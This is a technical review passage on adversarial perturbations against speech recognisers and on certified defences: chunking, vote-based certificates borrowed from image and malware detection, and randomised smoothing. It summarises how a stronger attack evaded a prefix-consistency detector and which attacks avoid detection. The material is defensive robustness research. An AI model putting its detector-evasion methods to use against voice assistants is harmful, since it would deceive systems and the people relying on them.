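| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 |
| 1/2 | Random, between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.653 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.633 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | Random, between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.785 |

When the attacker knew where the detector would cut the audio, the detector was only slightly better than chance. When the attacker prepared for one cut and the detector used another, the detector worked as well as before. Yang and colleagues concluded that a random cut makes the detector robust. But preparing for three cuts instead of one had already lowered the AUC against random cuts from 0.889 to 0.785, and they should have taken that drop as a sign that a better attack might lower it further.

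### How a stronger attack defeated it

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a later re-evaluation by researchers who considered Yang and colleagues' tests incomplete. The new attack, which included several cut points in its loss function, fooled the detector every time with only a little more noise.

The new attack had to make the recogniser produce the target sentence from the whole recording and the correct beginning of that sentence from the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the audio. At each step, the attacker counted the characters in the recogniser's current transcript of each shortened recording and used that many characters from the start of the target sentence as the goal. Taking the goal from the current full transcript would have made the parts of the loss conflict, because that transcript was still changing.

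Noise that worked at these three cuts also worked at the random cuts in between. A beginning cut at 60%, for example, is slightly longer than one that already gives the right text and slightly shorter than another that does. The largest change to any sample had a median size of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for an attack on the undefended recogniser. The detector therefore raised the peak of the attacker's noise by only about 12%.

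Both attacks used nearly the same loss function, so their results probably differed because of how well the optimisation ran. Yang and colleagues' attack sometimes failed even though nothing limited the loudness of the noise. An attacker with no such limit should always succeed, if only by replacing the speech altogether, so those failures suggest a flaw in the attack rather than a strength of the detector.

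The same approach could be used against random chunks. The attacker would add up the loss over many possible divisions of the audio, and the noise would have to work for chunks with different start points as well as different end points. That may be harder than fooling the prefix detector, because a chunk in the middle of a recording loses context on both sides. Finding out how much harder would require testing such an attack on independently processed chunks.

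### Attacks that do not cross the cut

An attacker can also avoid the detector by using noise whose effect does not depend on audio from both sides of the cut. Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on their two attacks, Occam and NI-Occam. Occam attacks commercial speech services over the internet and needs only the final transcript. NI-Occam plays its sound through a loudspeaker to voice assistants such as Siri and needs no output from the target. It takes another recording and rebuilds in it the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition.

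Zheng and colleagues used 40 attacked recordings and 40 ordinary commands, and cut each recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. The AUC for telling attacked recordings from ordinary ones was 100% for Occam but 68% for NI-Occam. They attribute the difference to NI-Occam's changes usually occupying only a small piece of the recording, so that a cut rarely separates parts of the noise that depend on each other.

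This fits the theory, since the detector cannot detect a short sound that is recognised the same way with or without its surroundings. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise's length. NI-Occam also contains the features of a real spoken command, which is how Zheng and colleagues explain its resistance to another defence, local smoothing. A natural command would also still be recognised after a cut, wherever it lay in the recording.

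Cutting the audio into chunks would confine a short adversarial command to one or two of them, but it could still do harm. The NI-Occam attack made several assistants recognise the phrase "Call my wife", which fits easily into a two-second chunk. Limiting the number of wrong words is therefore less useful for a voice assistant than for a transcript of a long meeting.

Splitting the audio was also ineffective against Occam when the target was a speaker identification system. After the audio was randomly cut into two parts, the attack still succeeded in 80% of cases against Microsoft's service. A speaker's identity, unlike a sentence, does not depend on the order of the sounds, and each part can contain the false voice characteristics by itself.

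Abdullah and colleagues had already found that a disturbance lasting the whole recording can also avoid detection. They removed weak frequency components throughout each recording and sent both the full recording and its first half to Google's recogniser. With 266 attacked and 534 clean recordings, the detector's AUC was 0.527, barely better than chance, even though they had not tried to evade it.

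Their attack has no target sentence, so it does not depend on the combined effect of different parts of the recording. The missing components cause mistakes in the first half whether or not the second half is present, and the two transcripts contain similar errors. About 20% of the attacked recordings produced no text, either in full or in half. Abdullah and colleagues left these out because two empty transcripts agree perfectly and would have counted as clean speech. Including them would have made the detector's results even worse.

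## Guarantees that depend on a bounded receptive field

Shao and colleagues tested their chunking defence only against particular attacks, so a better attack could still defeat it, as happened to Yang and colleagues' detector. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the output. A bounded receptive field makes such a proof simple when a program combines many separate results into one answer, because a short burst can alter only some of the results.

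### How a vote becomes a proof

Suppose a program identifies the language spoken in a ten-second recording. It cuts the recording into nine two-second windows that start one second apart, runs the model on each window separately, counts each output as one vote, and picks the language with the most votes. A half-second burst overlaps at most three of these windows. In the worst case, it moves three votes from the leading language to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by six.

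A perturbation that can alter at most Δ votes can shrink the leading class's lead by at most 2Δ, so that class stays ahead if its lead is larger than 2Δ.

| Vote without the burst | Lead | Worst case with Δ = 3 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 9 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 8 to 1 | 7 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 7 to 2 | 5 | 4 to 5 | Not guaranteed |

A 7-to-2 vote may still survive every real attack, but counting votes cannot prove it.

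The program can apply this rule without the clean recording. If the recording it receives produces a vote of 8 to 1, changing any single half-second of it could not change the winner, so the same recording without the burst would have produced the same answer.

The proof holds for noise of any loudness, but it requires independent windows, with no shared scale or stored results, and a limit on the number and length of the bursts. Two short bursts a few seconds apart can touch six windows, and the proof would then need a lead of more than 12 votes, which is impossible with nine. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection to image defences, whose guarantees rely on assumptions about the size and position of the altered area that do not always hold in practice.

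### Bands and masks in image classifiers

This kind of proof comes from research on image classifiers, where the attacker alters one square patch. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) ran a classifier on small parts of an image and counted the votes. An earlier method had kept randomly scattered pixels and deleted the rest. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 altered patch, four scattered pixels include an altered one 46% of the time, but a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time. The classifier can also be run on every block, because there are few of them, so the vote count is exact. The earlier method can only sample the possible selections of pixels, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

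Vertical bands worked better than square blocks. If a band starts at every column, a patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 bands of width s. Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, are 32 pixels wide, so a 5-by-5-pixel patch can change 8 of the 32 votes from four-pixel bands. Against patches of this size, Levine and Feizi certified the correct answer for 57.6% of the test images, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. On a spectrogram, a vertical band would be a time window that contains every frequency.

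PatchGuard, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, adds up scores instead of counting votes. Scores carry more information, but a few extreme ones can dominate the sum. PatchGuard therefore uses a network with a small receptive field, so a patch can alter only a limited region of the network's features. For each class, it then removes the region of that size with the highest score and compares the classes by their remaining scores.

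Suppose the unaltered features give a wrong class a total score of t, and the attacker adds a score of e in the altered region. If PatchGuard removes that region, t remains. If it removes a different region, that region must have a score of at least e, so no more than t remains. The attacker therefore cannot raise the wrong class's score above t, however large e is. To certify an image, the program checks that, for every possible position of the patch, the correct class still wins after losing both the features under the patch and the region that PatchGuard removes.

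On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of images against patches covering 1% of the image. It classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.6% for an undefended ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues also varied the receptive field.

| Receptive field in pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 × 33 | 96.5% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
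| 17 × 17 | 95.2% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 79.8% |

The largest receptive field gave the best clean accuracy, but it also let the patch affect more features, so the middle size was at least as good for certification. A network with small kernels computes all its features in one run and took 16.6 milliseconds per image with masking, compared with 404 milliseconds for classifying each band separately.

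### Votes over the bytes of a program

A computer program is a one-dimensional sequence of bytes, so malware detection is a closer parallel to audio. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) cut each file into non-overlapping chunks, classified each chunk separately as malicious or harmless, and took a majority vote. Changing p consecutive bytes can affect at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks of z bytes. A malicious file will still be classified as malicious after such a change if malicious votes originally outnumber harmless votes by at least 2Δ, because a tie counts as malicious.

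Accuracy on unaltered test files was 96.1% with 512-byte chunks and a convolutional network called MalConv. Certified accuracy depended on how much of the file the attacker could overwrite.

| Share of the file overwritten | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 0% |

When half the file is altered, no vote can be safe because the altered chunks could outvote the others. Larger chunks generally lowered certified accuracy because they left small files with only a few votes.

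*RS-Del* (2023) describes an alternative that deletes random bytes and votes over the results. Its certificates cover insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the file, but Gibert and colleagues consider the certified number of changes too small for current attacks. When they attacked 500 malicious files with 10,000 optimised bytes, the accuracy of random deletion fell from 97.8% to 73.8%, while that of chunk voting fell from 96.8% to 95.8%.

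Inserted bytes need separate treatment because they shift everything after them and so change every later chunk. Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding each section of the file to a whole number of chunks, so inserted content fills its own chunks. The votes of the original chunks then stay the same, and a lead of Δ is enough.

Audio has the same problem, but the same solution isn't available because a recording has no marked sections to pad. The burst that silenced Whisper came before the speech, so it delayed every word by 0.64 seconds. If the recording were cut every two seconds, that delay would change the contents of every chunk. A vote over fixed windows therefore gives a guarantee against noise added on top of existing sound, but not against noise that makes the recording longer.

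*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier detector, DRSM, that also uses windows of bytes. The paper's own method votes over random selections of features, such as counts of each byte value in the whole file. Altering one stretch of the file can change many of these counts, so the certificate limits the change in the features instead of the length of the altered stretch.

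### Why the words of an utterance cannot outvote one another

In all these tasks, every window provides evidence for the same answer, but the windows of an utterance contain different words. If noise turns "top" into "hop" in the first two seconds, a later window that contains only "the hill" cannot correct it. A bounded receptive field limits how many words a burst of noise can damage, but does not restore the damaged words.

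Overlapping windows give several readings of each word, but a burst that covers a word is present in every window that contains the word. Voting among the readings could therefore help only with words near the burst. Suppose two-second windows start at every frame and a word lies d seconds from the burst, where d is less than two. A fraction d/2 of the windows that contain the word avoid the burst, so clean windows are in the majority only if d is more than one second. The program could protect the same words without a vote by taking each word from the window centered on it, which extends one second to either side.

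A certificate for a transcript can therefore state only how much of the output a burst can change. With five separate two-second chunks, greedy CTC and 20-millisecond frames, a half-second burst can change the symbols at no more than 200 of the 500 frames. This guarantee does not identify the changed frames, and it bounds the WER only loosely. The 200 frames could hold 100 one-letter words separated by spaces, while ten seconds of LibriSpeech contain fewer than 30 words on average, so the proof alone would allow a WER of over 300%.

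*PatchCensor* (2021) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right answer, from certified detection, which guarantees an alarm when there is an attack. Counting chunks guarantees neither the right answer nor an alarm for the damaged words.

### Dividing a limited amount of noise

Counting chunks does not help against a full-length perturbation, but another kind of proof can if the total energy of the noise is limited. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) studies models that compute many outputs from one input. A collective certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of those outputs will stay the same under any single permitted perturbation.

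Suppose a recording has five independent chunks, and a separate proof for each chunk shows that its output is safe if the noise in that chunk has an energy below 1. An attacker with a total energy of 2.5 can make at most two chunks fail, because energy used in one chunk is not available for another. Checking the chunks one at a time would guarantee nothing, since the attacker has enough energy to break any one of them.

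This argument fails with a full receptive field. The same noise can affect every output, so an energy of 1 might be enough to change all five. It also fails if the limit applies to each audio sample, as in the attacks on Shao and colleagues' defence, because the attacker can then use the maximum strength in every chunk.

### Localised smoothing

The separate proofs can come from randomised smoothing. The program adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model each time, and takes the most frequent output. Suppose an output has a probability p above one half when the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no perturbation δ can change the most frequent output as long as

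‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A small perturbation only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy inputs, which is not enough to turn a clear majority into a minority.

Ordinary smoothing uses equally strong noise everywhere. In localised smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues use different noise for different outputs, weak in the parts of the input that matter most to an output and strong elsewhere. Output t is then safe as long as

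Σ_τ w_tτ δ_τ² < η_t

Here δ_τ is the change at time τ, and η_t grows with the size of the majority for output t. The weight w_tτ is small where the noise is strong. For Gaussian noise, it is 1 divided by the variance.

In this example, a recording has two halves and one output for each half. The noise in an output's own half has a standard deviation of 1, and η is 1 for both outputs. The table shows the least energy with which an attack could succeed.

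| Noise in the other half | To change one output | To change both |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as strong | 1 | 1.8 |
| Other half removed | 1 | 2 |

In the middle row, energy in the other half counts only one ninth as much. The lowest-energy attack on both outputs puts 0.9 in each half, which gives 0.9 + 0.9/9 = 1 for each output. Unequal noise therefore recovers most of the protection that comes from removing the other half. With many outputs, Schuchardt and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the division of energy that changes the most outputs.

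Localised smoothing can also base a guarantee on effective context without assuming that the model makes little use of distant input. If the model does depend on distant input, the strong noise added there lowers accuracy, but the certificate stays valid.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. They divided each image into a grid and used different noise for each cell's labels. They report that the method simultaneously achieved higher accuracy and stronger certificates than existing methods, both on images and for models that label the nodes of a network. They did not test it on speech. A CTC recogniser would be a natural candidate because each of its outputs has a fixed position in time, but each part of the recording would need its own set of noisy runs.

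### Smoothing the whole utterance

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, add equally strong noise to the whole utterance, so their method needs no locality. To obtain a certificate, they reduce the transcript to a yes-or-no question: is its WER, measured against a chosen sentence s, below k? If the answer is yes with a probability of at least p > 0.5 on the noisy recording, it remains yes with a probability above 0.5 after any perturbation smaller than

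R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p) )

*Position* (2025) gives the general form for classifiers, which uses the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With only two possible answers, the two terms in the brackets have the same size and opposite signs, so R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). The sentence s can be the model's own transcript, but the guarantee then covers stability, not correctness.

This radius is small. For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, R is 0.0128, while the random noise over a 7.4-second recording has a norm of about 3.4, nearly 270 times as large. Since the random noise has an SNR of 10 to 14 dB for most utterances, the certificate covers only perturbations at an SNR of about 60 dB or higher. It does not limit how long a perturbation lasts, whereas a voting proof limits the length of a burst but not its loudness.

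Olivier and Raj mainly tested smoothing as a practical defence, without certificates. Voting on complete sentences failed because 100 noisy runs typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they used ROVER, a program that aligns the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. This vote can restore words, since every run transcribes the whole utterance.

For DeepSpeech2 on the clean LibriSpeech test set with σ = 0.01, a single noisy run had a WER of 27%. Sentence voting over 100 runs left it at 27%, and ROVER with 16 runs lowered it to 20%. After further training on noisy speech, a single run had a WER of 11%, and ROVER lowered it to 9%.

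They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings, averaging the derivatives over 16 noisy runs to adapt it to the defence. The smoothed models in this table had the extra training.

| Defence | WER without attack | SNR of the successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |

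The fall from 27 to 14 dB means that the attacker needs about 20 times as much noise energy. Smoothing remained substantially effective against an attacker who knew about it, unlike the streaming version of the chunking defence. But it did not stop the attack, which still produced the target sentence with a WER of 8% or less. Simple MP3 compression also came within 2 dB of the weaker smoothing. It is unclear whether smoothing makes recognition of clean speech worse. The WER rose from 8% to 11% on these 100 recordings, but on the full test set it fell from 9.7% to 9%.

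Certification took too much computation because it requires a reliable lower limit on p. If 16 noisy runs all give a WER below k, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.65, and R is 0.38σ. If 10,000 runs all do, the lower limit is 0.9993 and R is 3.2σ. Olivier and Raj write that useful certificates take thousands of runs, and call this an open problem for large recognisers. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also describes the time required as the main weakness of randomised smoothing.

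### Where to add the noise

More recent certificates for audio apply to classification. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) cites two extensions of smoothing certificates to speech, one by Olivier and Raj for transcription and one by Korzh and colleagues (2025) for speaker recognition, which also has a single answer for the whole recording.

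Park and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on recognising spoken keywords in one-second clips and classifying environmental sounds in five-second clips, using 10,000 noisy runs per clip. With noise added to the waveform, they could certify the correct keyword for about 92% of the clips at every noise level. But even at the highest level, σ = 0.02, the median certificate covered only perturbations at an SNR of 66 dB or higher. Attack studies often allow much louder perturbations, at 20 or 30 dB.

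The median certified radius was 3.2σ in every setting, the largest that 10,000 runs can certify at the confidence level used. For a typical clip, the number of runs therefore limited the radius more than the classifier did.

The same radius can also protect some recordings less than others. At the lowest noise level, the median radius was 0.008 for both tasks, which corresponds to an SNR of 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the energy of the waveforms. Since they scaled all clips to the same average loudness, the difference in length explains all 7 dB. As a recording gets longer, the noise that a fixed radius covers gets weaker relative to the sound.

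The result also depends on where the program adds the noise. With σ = 0.02, adding it to the spectrogram instead of the waveform raised the share of certified environmental sounds from 65.5% to 68.4%. But this certificate applies to changes in the spectrogram up to a limit, and there is no direct way to convert that limit into one for the waveform.

If the program clips the waveform after adding the noise, the certificate applies to the classifier and the clipping step together. In the keyword test, clipping changed the waveform about 270 times as much as the noise did, and the certified share fell from 92.3% to 80.1%. Normalization over the whole recording would invalidate a proof based on separate windows, but the smoothing certificate stays valid because normalization can also count as part of the smoothed model.
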